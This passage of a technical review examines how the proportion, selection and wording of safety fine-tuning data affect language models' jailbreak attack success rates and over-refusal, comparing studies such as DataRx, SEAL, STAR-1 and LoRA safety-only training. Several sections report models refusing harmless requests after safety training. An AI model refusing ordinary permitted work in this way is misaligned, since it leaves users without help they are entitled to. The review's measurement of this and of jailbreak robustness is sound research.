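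GPT-4 seems reliable enough as a judge for ranking the models. Human annotators judged about twice as many responses harmful as GPT-4 did, but they put four of the models in the same order. Aakanksha and colleagues left a bigger gap by not testing over-refusal, which the 200 general prompts could not reveal. The missing test may be why training on safety data alone looks so good.

In *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2024), Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues used the 15% mixture as a baseline for model merging. They trained one model on general data and another on safety data, then interpolated between their weights along an arc instead of a straight line. For DPO, the merged model reduced harmful responses by 57.8% and had a win rate of 78.0%, beating the 15% mixture on both measures. Part of the advantage may come from tuning, because the researchers searched over merging weights but kept the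 mixture at 15%.

### Training on safety data alone

The most recent version of the argument is that no mixture is needed. Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, first confirmed on finished assistants that the share matters when training changes all of the weights. They added 4,000 to 20,000 general examples to 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe responses, so the safety share ranged from 50% down to 17%. More general data protected the models' abilities but reduced the gain in safety, and no ratio avoided the trade-off.

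This comes from a different situation than Llama 2 and Tülu 3, which it seems to contradict. The Llama 2 and Tülu 3 developers were building an assistant from a pretrained model, with hundreds of thousands of general examples and safety shares of 12% or less. Mou and colleagues were adapting a finished assistant, with far less general data and much larger safety shares.

They then trained on the 4,000 safety examples alone with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). The table compares supervised fine-tuning (SFT) methods on two models. MT-Bench scores conversations from 1 to 10, and MATH contains competition math problems.

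| Model and training | ASR on WildJailbreak | MT-Bench | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 40.05% | 7.65 | 70.4 | 71.2 |
| All weights, safety data only | 0.05% | 6.64 | 67.2 | 60.4 |
| All weights, 25% safety data | 16.25% | 6.80 | 68.8 | 61.4 |
| LoRA, safety data only | 7.80% | 7.64 | 69.5 | 70.2 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, before training | 18.30% | 7.43 | 54.5 | 45.8 |
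| All weights, safety data only | 0.05% | 6.06 | 9.3 | 32.6 |
| All weights, 25% safety data | 15.30% | 7.10 | 63.4 | 42.0 |
| LoRA, safety data only | 0.45% | 7.31 | 53.5 | 45.6 |

On both models, LoRA gave a lower ASR than the 25% mixture and kept the other scores close to their original values. The Llama model that scored 9.3 on MMLU was probably failing to answer at all, since random guessing among four options would give 25. When Mou and colleagues read the outputs of such models, they saw them often refuse harmless requests.

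LoRA reduced general abilities more in other tests. Mistral-7B lost 3.4 points on MMLU, and Qwen2.5-14B lost 3.8 on MATH. With DPO instead of SFT, LoRA preserved abilities but lowered the ASR of Qwen2.5-7B only to 29.4%. The LoRA runs also used a learning rate ten times as high, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the method. Mou and colleagues did not train LoRA on mixed data, so their results do not show whether some general data would have helped.

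This recipe removes the need to choose a share, but the developer still has to choose the rank, which limits how many independent directions the update can use. Mou and colleagues found that a very low rank could damage other abilities more, and that a 14-billion-parameter model needed a rank of 16. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025), which covers models that reason at length before answering, reports that a rank of 1 gave the best balance of safety and reasoning and that a higher rank than necessary hurt reasoning. The developer may therefore need to run a small search for the rank.

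### Why a low-rank update might not interfere

Mou and colleagues explain their result with linear algebra. A weight matrix W₀ turns an input vector x into W₀x. Singular value decomposition writes the matrix as

W₀ = U₀ S₀ V₀ᵀ

where the columns of V₀ are the input directions to which the matrix responds and S₀ holds the strength of each response. Fine-tuning adds an update ΔW with its own input directions V_Δ, so the new output is W₀x + ΔWx. If the two sets of directions are at right angles, then

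V_Δᵀ V₀ ≈ 0

and an input that lies along the original directions passes through ΔW almost unchanged from zero: the update adds nothing to it.

Suppose the original weights W₀ double the first coordinate of an input and ignore the second, while the fine-tuning update ΔW multiplies the second by five and ignores the first. An ordinary request with coordinates (3, 0) gives 6 before and after training. A jailbreak with coordinates (3, 1) gives 6 before training and 11 after, so the update changes the model's response to the jailbreak but not to the ordinary request.

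To test this, Mou and colleagues first measured how much each method changed the model's weights. LoRA changed them more than full training did in most layers, so its advantage did not come from making smaller changes. They then compared the models' internal representations of ordinary and jailbreak requests before and after training. LoRA shifted the representations of ordinary requests less than full training did, and shifted those of jailbreak requests more.

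Finally, they measured the overlap between the eight strongest input directions of W₀ and those of ΔW, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. The largest overlap was usually below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full training. LoRA updates trained on 4,000 finance or coding examples overlapped more with W₀ than the safety update did and damaged other abilities more, which suggests that safety is unusually easy to separate.

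The overlap measure is weaker evidence than it looks. The test covers only eight of the thousands of directions a weight matrix can respond to. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the size of Llama 3.1-8B's representations, two random directions typically have an overlap of about 0.016, and the largest of 64 such values would be about 0.04. A result below 0.1 is therefore not far from what an arbitrary update would give. The contrast with full training is more informative, but Mou and colleagues did not vary the overlap by itself to see whether the damage changed with it.

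Their evidence also doesn't settle the question of over-refusal. The ordinary requests in the representation test came from AlpacaEval and did not resemble harmful ones. WildJailbreak's test set contains 210 harmless prompts written to look like jailbreaks, but the published rates are all multiples of 0.05%, which is consistent with counting only its 2,000 harmful prompts. A low LoRA rank does not always prevent over-refusal either. Bianchi and colleagues trained their models with LoRA at rank 4, and the one with 2,000 safety examples still refused more than half of the safe XSTest prompts.

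## The case that the choice of examples matters more than their share

Several studies suggest that safety examples are not interchangeable, because two mixtures with the same safety share can produce very different models. Developers treat the examples as interchangeable both when they search for the best share and when they fix it at 3%. If the studies are right, searching for the best share adjusts the wrong variable.

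### One share, two datasets

In their DataRx experiments, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned assistants on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and varied the amount of safety data added from two public datasets, BeaverTails and Aegis. With random examples from BeaverTails, the models became less safe as the share of safety data rose. A small number of Aegis examples sharply lowered the attack success rate, although adding more sometimes raised it again.

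The gap between safety datasets was already large at the 100-to-1 ratio used in the paper's main comparisons. After training on GSM8K with no safety data, Llama 3 had an attack success rate (ASR) of 31%. Adding 72 examples from BeaverTails raised it to 68%, while adding 72 from Aegis lowered it to 5%. The table gives the average ASR over all seven fine-tuning tasks, and "Chosen" means that the DataRx method picked the examples.

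| Model | Task data only | BeaverTails, random | BeaverTails, chosen | Aegis, random | Aegis, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 20.2% | 59.2% | 13.7% | 7.5% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.1% | 50.1% | 12.3% | 13.8% | 4.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 78.8% | 88.3% | 62.4% | 37.8% | 30.0% |

Zhang and colleagues blame noisy examples in BeaverTails. In one, the user asks how to slip an insect into someone's food, and the supposedly safe answer describes a friend who enjoys eating bugs and how to get him to try a new kind. The model had refused this request before fine-tuning, so training on the pair would teach it to comply. For Aegis, they suggest that the model may overfit when the safety examples cover too few kinds of risk.

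### Which safety examples help

In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) sorted the 2,483 examples that Bianchi and colleagues had released as safety data into four types: refusals of harmful requests, safe answers to harmful requests without a refusal, refusals of harmless requests, and helpful answers to harmless requests. One of the unnecessary refusals responds to a question about robbery laws in Kentucky by explaining that robbery is illegal.

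They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 general examples plus 50 examples of one type at a time. Refusals of harmful requests reduced harmful answers the most. They then sampled only from these refusals, evenly across categories of harm, and compared this with random sampling. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on SALAD-Bench, a set of harmful requests that includes jailbreaks.

| Safety examples added | 50 | 100 | 150 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
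|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50.7% | 38.7% | 27.4% | 14.4% | 8.7% | 7.1% |
| Refusals, spread over categories | 46.9% | 31.4% | 20.4% | 11.9% | 7.8% | 6.3% |

Choosing the examples carefully lowered the ASR by up to 7 points, but raising the number of random examples from 50 to 500 lowered it by 42 points. At 150 examples, careful choice lowered the ASR about as much as adding 50 random examples, and at 500 the difference between chosen and random examples was under a point. These results suggest that the number of examples matters more than which ones are chosen, at least when the dataset is reasonably clean.

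BeaverTails seems to be a different case. Pham and colleagues took about 3,000 of its harmful requests with unsafe answers and had GPT-4o mini rewrite the answers as refusals, which cost about $0.70. At every sample size, the rewritten examples gave a lower attack success rate than random pairs labeled safe in BeaverTails.

DataRx also looks at what the model already does. It starts with 100 refusals and 100 compliant answers to harmful requests. For each layer of the model, it averages the internal representations of the refusals into a centre C_r and those of the compliant answers into a centre C_c. The refusal score of any request and answer d is

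R(d) = average over layers of [cos(h(d), C_r) − cos(h(d), C_c)]

where h(d) is the representation of the pair at that layer and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The method then has the model answer each request in the safety dataset and computes

gap = R(request with reference answer) − R(request with the model's own answer)

The method keeps the examples with the largest gaps between the reference response's score and the model's own. For a request about defacing Mount Rushmore, the reference refusal scored 0.14 and the model's own answer −0.10, a gap of 0.24. For the insect request, the reference scored −0.11 and the model's own refusal 0.16, a gap of −0.27, so the example ranked near the bottom.

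Much of the improvement comes from a simpler step. DataRx considers only refusals of harmful requests, as Pham and colleagues do. On BeaverTails with Llama 3, their sampling method brought the ASR down from 59.2% to 27.9%, and DataRx brought it down to 13.7%. Keeping only refusals and spreading them over categories therefore gave about two-thirds of the gain, and the gap score at most the rest. (A second comparison by Zhang and colleagues puts the DataRx figure at 17.2%, which would make the score's contribution smaller.)

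### The same number of examples

Safety data can also differ in what they contain besides refusals. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* compares a set of 2,400 examples, half of them benign counterparts, with random samples of the same size from two larger datasets: TRIDENT-Edge, which has no benign counterparts, and WildJailbreak, which has some. The table gives averages for a Llama 3.1 model over six tests of harmful requests and five of harmless ones.

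| Safety data | Examples | Unsafe rate | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected set | 2,400 | 4.4% | 27.7% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, random sample | 2,400 | 2.3% | 52.0% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, all | 19,000 | 2.0% | 49.2% |
| WildJailbreak, random sample | 2,400 | 17.7% | 36.8% |
| WildJailbreak, all | 262,000 | 10.8% | 28.5% |

Using eight times as much TRIDENT-Edge data changed both rates by 3 points or less, while switching to another dataset of the same size changed them by 15 points. More WildJailbreak data did help, but bringing over-refusal close to the selected set's level took more than a hundred times as many examples.

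How the examples were selected also affected the results. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features people can interpret, such as financial fraud. It finds features that are more active on safety data than on general data, then picks requests that cover as many of them as possible per word. When a language model chose the safety features from their descriptions instead, the resulting 2,400 examples gave almost the same unsafe rate but 39.1% over-refusal.

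Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, worked with models that reason at length before answering. They trained only on safety examples, so the safety share was 100% in every run. They collected 41,000 harmful requests, had DeepSeek-R1 reason through a written safety policy for each, and had GPT-4o score the results. They kept only examples with full marks, then balanced categories and sources, which left 1,000. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on these gave safe responses to 93.3% of harmful requests. The rate was 83.9% after training on 1,000 lower-scoring examples and 70.6% after training on 40,000 examples from SafeChain, an earlier dataset.

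The model trained on the 1,000 best examples also refused harmless requests. To reduce this, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write a benign variant of each harmful request and kept 915 after filtering. Averaged over two models, adding these 915 variants raised the rate of correct compliance on XSTest from 68.9% to 78.1% and lowered the safety rate from 94.0% to 90.3%. Scores on reasoning tests rose from 56.3% to 57.2%. The safety share was still 100% if the benign variants count as safety data, but it fell to 52% if only the harmful requests count.

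### Hard prompts and benign lookalikes

In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) measured how much benign counterparts change the result when the harmful half of the data stays the same. They had Llama 3 8B answer each of 5,000 jailbreak prompts 64 times, and three judge models voted on whether each answer was harmful. They kept the 2,388 prompts that the model answered safely only some of the time, and paired each one with one of the model's own safe answers.

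They trained one model on the hardest half of these prompts, which most often produced harmful answers, and another on a random half. They then repeated both runs with one benign counterpart after every harmful prompt. These benign prompts use the role-play and hypothetical framing of jailbreaks but make harmless requests. The last column gives refusal rates on two tests made up of such prompts.

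| Training data for Llama 3 8B | ASR on WildJailbreak | Refusal of benign lookalikes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4%, 20.2% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8%, 80.4% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6%, 74.3% |
| Hardest half with benign counterparts | 5.1% | 49.0%, 51.2% |
| Random half with benign counterparts | 7.9% | 30.0%, 39.8% |

Training on harmful prompts alone led the model to refuse 74–84% of prompts that only looked like jailbreaks. Mixing one to one cut this to 30–51% but raised the attack success rate (ASR) by 3.0 to 4.8 points. Llama 3.2 3B, a smaller model, refused 90–94% of the lookalikes before mixing and 52–72% after, and its ASR rose by 2.3 to 5.9 points. In a control run on the same number of plain harmless prompts, refusal of the lookalikes rose by no more than 10 points on either model, so fine-tuning in general does not explain the high refusal rates after harmful-only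 training.

Moving from harmful prompts alone to an even mix changes a proportion as well as the kind of data, so a search over proportions could have found this improvement. Comparing the hardest half with a random half tests the choice of examples more cleanly, because both mixed runs have the same proportions and the same benign prompts. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the hardest prompts gave an ASR 2.8 points lower than random ones did, but raised refusal of the lookalikes by 11 to 19 points. The 3-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. Choosing harder prompts made both models safer but more prone to over-refusal, as a larger safety share would.

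This matters for DataRx, which also favours requests that the model currently handles badly. Zhang and colleagues report that a lower ASR generally came with more refusals on XSTest in their experiments too. Gupta and colleagues used a single random seed for each setting, so small gaps could be noise, but the gap in refusals is large and appears in both models.

### How the answer is worded

Two mixtures can contain the same requests in the same proportions and still differ in their answers. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned four pretrained models on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples, so safety data made up 20% of the mixture. Most answers in the safety data open with a stock refusal, such as an apology and a statement that the assistant cannot help, and then explain why the request is harmful. They made versions of the safety data with only the refusal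 sentence, only the reasons, or both.

The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, then Mistral 7B. The harmless requests come from XSTest and the harmful ones from MaliciousInstruct, a set of plainly worded requests.

| Answers in the safety data | Harmless requests answered | Harmful requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal sentence, then reasons | 39%, 49% | 2%, 0% |
| Refusal sentence only | 48%, 56% | 2%, 1% |
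| Reasons only | 71%, 75% | 6%, 6% |
| Reasons that name the requested act | 80%, 83% | 5%, 8% |

Removing the refusal sentence raised Llama's compliance with harmless requests by 32 points and with harmful ones by 4 points. On four tests that include jailbreaks, the model trained on reasons alone fulfilled 20% of harmful requests on average, compared with 21% for the model trained on both parts. The loss of safety therefore seems small, although compliance with plain harmful requests tripled from a low base.

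Kim and Kim argue that a fixed opening lets the model connect surface features of a request, such as the word "kill", directly to a refusal. In their experiments, moving the refusal sentence to the end of the answer raised Llama's compliance on XSTest from 39% to 60%. Using 15 different wordings of the refusal instead of one raised it to 55%. With the harmless fixed opening "Thank you for asking!", compliance was only 44%, so a repeated opening can lower compliance even when it contains no refusal.

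In another test, they put the refusal sentence back only in answers to requests containing one chosen word, about 51 of the 256. When the word was "shoot", compliance with harmless requests about shooting fell from 88% to 72%, while compliance with those about drugs stayed at 80%. The effect was less specific for "money". Compliance with harmless money questions fell from 60% to 36% when the refusals were attached to that word, but it also fell to 42% when they were attached to any of the other words.

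These results complicate the advice to pick refusals. Pham and colleagues found that refusals of harmful requests were the strongest safety signal, but their examples came from the same collection that Kim and Kim edited, where most refusals contain both a stock sentence and reasons. Their experiment therefore does not separate the effects of the two. DataRx could favour the stock sentence, since it ranks answers higher when their representations lie close to those of known refusals, and its highest-ranked examples tend to be short. Nobody tested this directly.

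### Learning which examples to keep

DataRx and the sampling methods select among the safety examples. *SEAL* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead selects among the task examples, removing those that would damage the model's safety. This could help a developer who offers fine-tuning on customers' data, which may contain harmful examples that nobody has checked.

SEAL gives each of the N task examples a weight σⱼ, which it computes from a learned number ωⱼ:

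σⱼ(ω) = exp(ωⱼ) / Σₗ exp(ωₗ)

The weights solve an optimization problem with two levels:

min over ω: (1/M) Σᵢ ℓ(θ*(ω); safe example i)

where θ*(ω) = argmin over θ: (1/N) Σⱼ σⱼ(ω) ℓ(θ; task example j)

Here ℓ is the average loss per token and M is the number of examples in a separate safe dataset. The lower level trains a model on the weighted task data. The upper level adjusts the weights so that the trained model also has a low loss on the safe data, which the lower level doesn't use for training.

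Solving the lower level completely for every change of weights would require a full training run each time. Shen and colleagues therefore combine the levels into one objective:

(1 − γ) · safe loss + γ · [weighted task loss − lowest weighted task loss any model could reach]

The term in brackets is zero when the model has solved the lower level, so it penalizes a model that has not. The constant γ lies between 0 and 1 and grows during training. The algorithm keeps two models. The first, θ, trains on both the safe data and the weighted task data. The second, θ̂, trains on the weighted task data alone and estimates the lowest reachable loss. For each task example zⱼ that the algorithm draws, it then updates the weights:

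new ω = ω − α [ℓ(θ; zⱼ) − ℓ(θ̂; zⱼ)] ∇σⱼ(ω)

where α is the step size. Suppose an example has a loss of 1.4 under the first model and 0.9 under the second. The model that also has to fit the safe data predicts this example worse, which suggests that the two conflict, so the example loses weight. If the losses were the other way round, it would gain weight. At the end, the developer ranks the examples by weight, keeps the top p percent and fine-tunes the original model on those.

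Storing a second model takes a lot of memory, so Shen and colleagues ran their experiments with a variant that leaves it out. They assume that a large model could fit every task example almost perfectly, so the second model's loss would be close to zero. The update then depends only on the loss ℓ(θ; zⱼ). But during training, an example can have a high loss either because it conflicts with the safe data or because it is difficult, and the variant cannot distinguish these cases. DoReMi uses excess loss in pretraining to avoid a similar problem.

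The main tests of SEAL mixed 90,000 ordinary instruction examples with 22,000 potentially unsafe ones and kept the best 80%. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of a model trained on all the data, so a win rate of 50% means no difference. With Llama 3 8B, SEAL won 69.3% of comparisons on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests. Adding 2–3% safety data without any filtering won 64.5%, and doing both won 77.3%, so the added safety data still helped when the task data was filtered.

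Keeping 80% of the data was a convenient setting, because the dataset was built to be about 80% safe. On another model, Merlinite 7B, keeping a random 20% of the data improved the safety win rate by 15.2 points, slightly more than the 14.2 to 14.5 points from keeping the 20% that SEAL ranked highest. Training on less task data probably erodes less safety whichever examples remain. At 80%, selection helped, with gains of 15.7 to 19.1 points compared with 5.0 for a random choice. When the task data contained nothing harmful, SEAL's average gain over ordinary fine-tuning was only 1.5 points.

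### The share after selection

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, adapted SEAL to medical advice. They found that its weights can pile up on a few examples. In one test, the top 5% of examples held 42% of the total weight, and the rest had weights so close to zero that their order meant little. To prevent this, they add a penalty to the objective that is lowest when all weights are equal:

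λ Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ

where pⱼ is the weight of example j after scaling the weights to add up to one, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With it, the top 5% held 13%. In a comparison on 25,000 medical examples, of which each method kept 20,000, Llama 3.1 8B trained on their selection gave safe answers to 69.3% of patients' questions. With SEAL's selection it gave 64.7%, and with a random one 62.9%.

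They also separate two quantities that a single safety share would merge. The fraction p determines which candidate examples survive the selection. The weight ρ determines how much the surviving examples count in the final training:

ρ · loss on safety data + (1 − ρ) · loss on unscreened medical data

The safety data consist of 25,000 clinician-reviewed examples and the 20,000 selected examples. Training draws from the safety data with probability ρ, so ρ is a safety share in the usual sense. The experiments used five values of ρ and kept the selected examples fixed.

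| ρ | Llama 3.1 8B, medical score | Llama 3.1 8B, safe answers | Qwen3 8B, medical score | Qwen3 8B, safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.9 | 38.0% | 33.5 | 69.7% |
| 0.25 | 20.5 | 42.7% | 33.9 | 71.9% |
| 0.50 | 21.3 | 55.6% | 34.2 | 78.5% |
| 0.75 | 20.1 | 64.2% | 33.2 | 82.6% |
| 1 | 19.8 | 74.7% | 33.0 | 86.3% |

The share had a much larger effect than the selection method. For Llama, switching from random selection to the best method raised safety by 6.4 points, while raising ρ from 0.5 to 1 raised it by 19.1. This is evidence against the claim that the share is the wrong variable. However, the safety data were full medical answers with the risky parts revised, and the medical score barely depended on ρ. Refusals would probably reduce the medical score much more at a high share. Shi and colleagues also did not vary p, so they could not see whether stricter selection would have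 changed the best ρ.

### Treating each kind of example as a dataset

Supporters of mixture search reply that a developer can split the safety data into plain refusals, refusals of jailbreaks, benign counterparts and answers that give only reasons, and then give each kind its own weight in the mixture. If the search measures ASR, it can reduce the weight of a bad source such as the random BeaverTails sample. A3 already sets a separate weight for each of 50 or more categories of request. SEAL takes this to the limit by weighting each example separately, with non-negative weights that add up to one, as in a mixture of N datasets with one example each.

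Each further split of the safety data makes the search harder. In steps of 5%, there are 21 possible mixtures of two datasets, 1,771 of four and 10,626 of five. Mixing laws remove the need to test them all, but the fine-tuning law of Li, Liu and Xing would need 9 runs for two datasets and 21 for five. Each kind of safety data also has fewer examples, so the search has to repeat them more often to give that kind a large share. With some algorithms, splitting would also change the total safety share. AutoMixAlign sets a minimum weight for every dataset, so splitting one safety dataset into four, alongside one general dataset, would raise the lowest possible safety share from 5% to 8%.

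Splitting the data by kind also leaves variation within each kind, as MOSAIC's different safety scores at one fixed ratio suggest. No choice of proportions could have produced the gain that Kim and Kim got by rewriting 256 answers, because a search can only assign weights to answers that already exist.

The best share found by a search also depends on the examples used in it. Zhang and colleagues varied the safety share on GSM8K using either random BeaverTails examples or ones chosen by DataRx. With the random examples, the ASR rose as the share increased, but the chosen examples largely prevented this. A developer who searched with the random examples would conclude that the best safety share was zero, and would have to search again after cleaning the data.

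## How sharply refusal changes as the safety share grows

The three positions imply different response curves, which relate the safety share, or the number of safety examples, to a measured behaviour such as the attack success rate (ASR). Mixture search is worthwhile if the behaviour keeps changing over the range of shares a developer might choose, and changes smoothly enough for a few trials to find the best share. A small fixed share is enough if the curve levels off at a small share. If the choice of examples matters most, each dataset has its own curve, as BeaverTails and Aegis did in DataRx.

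### Four shapes

| Shape | What happens as safety data grow | Formulas that can represent it |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Each addition changes the behaviour by about the same amount | Linear regression, the exponential law |
| Saturating | The first additions change it most, and later ones hardly at all | The exponential law, BiMix |
| Threshold | Little changes at first, then the behaviour shifts abruptly | S-shaped score formulas, decision trees |
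| Rising then falling | The measure climbs to a peak and comes back down | Decision trees, some S-shaped score formulas |

With two datasets, the exponential law has one slope for each loss, so the loss it predicts can only rise or only fall as the safety share grows. A falling loss falls fastest at the start, so the law cannot predict a long flat stretch followed by a drop. The score formula of Li, Gu and Zhang is S-shaped and can approximate a threshold. It can also produce a peak if it combines one loss that falls with the safety share and another that rises. Decision trees can fit any shape, but only where the developer has run trials.

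The Hill function, which pharmacologists use to relate a dose to its effect, covers the first three shapes:

effect = E · pⁿ / (hⁿ + pⁿ)

Here p is the share, E is the largest possible effect, h is the share that produces half of it, and n sets the steepness. If n is 1, the effect grows almost in a straight line for shares far below h, then levels off. If n is large, there is a threshold near h. Suppose h is 3%. With n = 1, a share of 2% gives 40% of the full effect and a share of 4% gives 57%. With n = 8, they give 4% and 91%. A developer who tested only 1% and 10% would see a large improvement in both cases and could not tell whether the change was gradual or sharp.

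### Safety levels off before over-refusal does

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ContraSafe-VL*, tested seven amounts of safety data on a model that answers questions about images. Their dataset has 53,101 requests, each with an image and a question, and 54% are unsafe. Many come in pairs that share a question but have different images, only one of which makes the request unsafe. For example, a request for help planning an event can become unsafe if the image shows a riot. After SFT on 20,000 of these examples, they trained the model further with DPO and a similar loss that compares two images instead of two answers. The table shows how the result changed with the number of examples in this later stage. The safety score is the percentage of responses to unsafe requests that a judge model found harmless.

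| Examples | Safety score | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 87.90 | 4.06% |
| 5,000 | 91.35 | 5.01% |
| 10,000 | 93.21 | 7.02% |
| 20,000 | 95.85 | 8.86% |
| 30,000 | 96.73 | 8.46% |
| 50,000 | 96.40 | 7.21% |
| 53,101 | 96.89 | 6.26% |

The model was apparently Qwen2-VL-7B, which scored 87.14 before this stage. About 89% of the total safety gain came from the first 20,000 examples, and later examples added little. Over-refusal more than doubled over the same range, then fell at each of the next three steps. A developer who stopped at 20,000 because safety had levelled off would have chosen the amount with the most over-refusal. A straight line through the results at 1,000 and 20,000 examples would have predicted about 17% over-refusal for the full dataset, but the actual rate was 6%.

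These figures are for different numbers of safety examples, not different shares, because the training set contained only safety data. If the smaller sets were random samples, the balance of safe and unsafe requests was the same at every size, so the fall in over-refusal must come from more varied examples or longer training. Wu and colleagues trained for one pass through the data, so both increased with the size of the set.

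Over-refusal also rose and fell with AltTrain, a training set for models that reason at length before answering, described in *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Each example teaches the model to restate the request, judge in a sentence whether it is harmful, and then either stop or solve the problem. The standard set has about 900 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. The table gives the average rate of harmful answers over six tests and the over-refusal rate on XSTest for two versions of DeepSeek's R1.

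| Examples | R1-7B, harmful answers | R1-7B, over-refusal | R1-8B, harmful answers | R1-8B, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.2% | 0% | 83.5% | 0.4% |
| 500 | 7.2% | 71.6% | 4.6% | 22.0% |
| 1,000 | 14.3% | 31.6% | 4.8% | 14.0% |
| 3,000 | 10.4% | 2.4% | 4.7% | 2.4% |

The rate of harmful answers had levelled off by 500 examples, but over-refusal was still changing at 3,000. Average scores on mathematics and coding stayed within 2 points across the three training sizes. The researchers suggest that a small set teaches the model to assess harmfulness, while a larger one shows it enough kinds of request to do so accurately. They tested only three sizes, so over-refusal could peak anywhere below 1,000 examples.

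In other experiments, over-refusal rose with more safety data and did not come back down. Bianchi and colleagues saw this with up to 2,000 examples, and so did Meta with Llama 2-Chat. Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, saw it at a much larger scale. They collected 61,830 harmful requests, most of them worded as jailbreaks, in a dataset called Egida and used parts of it to train four finished assistants with DPO. Llama-3.1-70B's refusal rate on OR-Bench was stable up to about 2,000 examples and passed 20% near 4,000. After 50,000 examples, Llama-3.1-8B refused up to 35% of the main OR-Bench prompts and 70% of the hardest ones. The effect also depends on the model, since Qwen-2.5-72B's refusal rate stayed flat even at 100,000 examples.

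Over-refusal came back down only in ContraSafe-VL and AltTrain, which both include harmless requests. The simplest explanation is that more data corrects over-refusal only if some of the added examples show the model which requests it should answer. But the experiments differ in many other ways, and none compares data with and without harmless requests at several sizes.

### Steady curves

The same training method can produce different curves in different models. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found that in three of their four models, most of the fall in attack success rate came from the first 2,000 examples, while in Qwen-2.5-7B the rate kept falling in a roughly straight line. Learning rate does not explain the difference, because Llama-3.1-8B levelled off at the same learning rate as Qwen. Llama may have learned to rank most pairs correctly sooner, after which DPO changes a model very little,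 while Qwen was still learning from each new batch.

False refusals can also fall steadily while the safety share stays fixed. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Before Refusal*, trained Llama-2-7B on 1,800 general examples and 200 safety examples, a safety share of 10%. They varied how many of the 200 refusals began with a written reflection on the request, from none to all in steps of a tenth. False refusals on XSTest fell consistently as this fraction rose, while safety and general knowledge hardly changed. With half of the refusals rewritten, the model's answers mixed both styles. For example, when asked how to kill a Python process, it advised against doing so and then suggested restarting it.

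### A worked example

Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses*, compared two ways of using a small number of harmful requests. The baseline is the method of Bianchi and colleagues, which adds safe answers to 20,000 general examples. The new method adds harmful answers and trains the model to move away from them. For each token y of a harmful answer, it adds this term to the loss:

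−λ ‖e(y) − Σ_w Q(w) e(w)‖²

where e(w) is the embedding of token w (the vector that represents it), Q(w) is the probability the model gives to w as the next token, and λ is a weight. Lowering the loss makes the model's average prediction less similar to the harmful token, so the training also discourages words with a similar meaning.

The table gives the ASR of both methods. The counts in brackets are reconstructions, because Lu and colleagues report only percentages.

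| Added examples | Share of the mixture | ASR, moving away from harmful answers | ASR, ordinary safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5% | 63.0% (29 of 46) | 69.6% (32 of 46) |
| 300 | 1.5% | 34.8% (16 of 46) | 73.3% (33 of 45) |
| 500 | 2.4% | 26.1% (12 of 46) | 63.0% (29 of 46) |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 19.6% (9 of 46) | 60.0% (27 of 45) |

The new method's results are close to an exponential decay towards a floor:

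ASR = 19 + 74 exp(−N/195)

where N is the number of added examples. The formula gives 63%, 35%, 25% and 19%. A power law, like the one in BiMix, fits almost as well. The formula 63 × (N/100)^−0.51 gives 63%, 36%, 28% and 19%. The two curves part outside the tested range. At 2,000 examples, the exponential predicts 19% and the power law 14%. Below about 40 examples, the power law predicts an ASR above 100%, which is impossible. This is the same weakness that led Ye and colleagues to reject powers of the share.

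The test was too small to decide between the two predictions. Six of the eight percentages match whole numbers out of 46 and the other two match whole numbers out of 45, so the test probably used 46 prompts, or possibly a multiple of 46. With 46 prompts, an attack success rate of 19% has a standard error of about 6 points, which is larger than the gap between the predictions. The fall from 29 successful attacks to 9 is much too large to be noise, but the fall from 32 to 27 with ordinary safe answers could be noise, so that curve could be flat or gently falling.

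Lu and colleagues tuned λ separately for each number of examples, so the new method's curve does not show the effect of the share alone. For Llama 7B, they raised λ from 0.83 at 1,000 examples to 9 at 100, which roughly cancelled the tenfold drop in how often the harmful examples appeared. The curve therefore mostly shows the effect of training on fewer different examples at a similar total emphasis.

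Ordinary safe answers did much better on plainly worded requests. On four such sets totaling 518 requests, Llama 7B gave 80 harmful answers after training with 100 safe examples, then 50, 27 and 14 as the number of examples rose to 1,000. Llama 3.1 8B gave 88, 27, 9 and 1. The curve clearly levels off on these tests, and a developer could reasonably stop at 500 or 1,000 examples. Results on the ASR test suggest that the same 1,000 examples gave little protection against harder requests. The curve's shape therefore depends on the test as well as the data.

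### Share or number

A developer who doubles the general data should also double the safety data if behaviour depends on the safety share, but need not if it depends on the number of safety examples. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of share and number for unsafe data in image generators. They trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model on seven collections of images and measured how many of its outputs were unsafe, mostly on prompts written to provoke such images.

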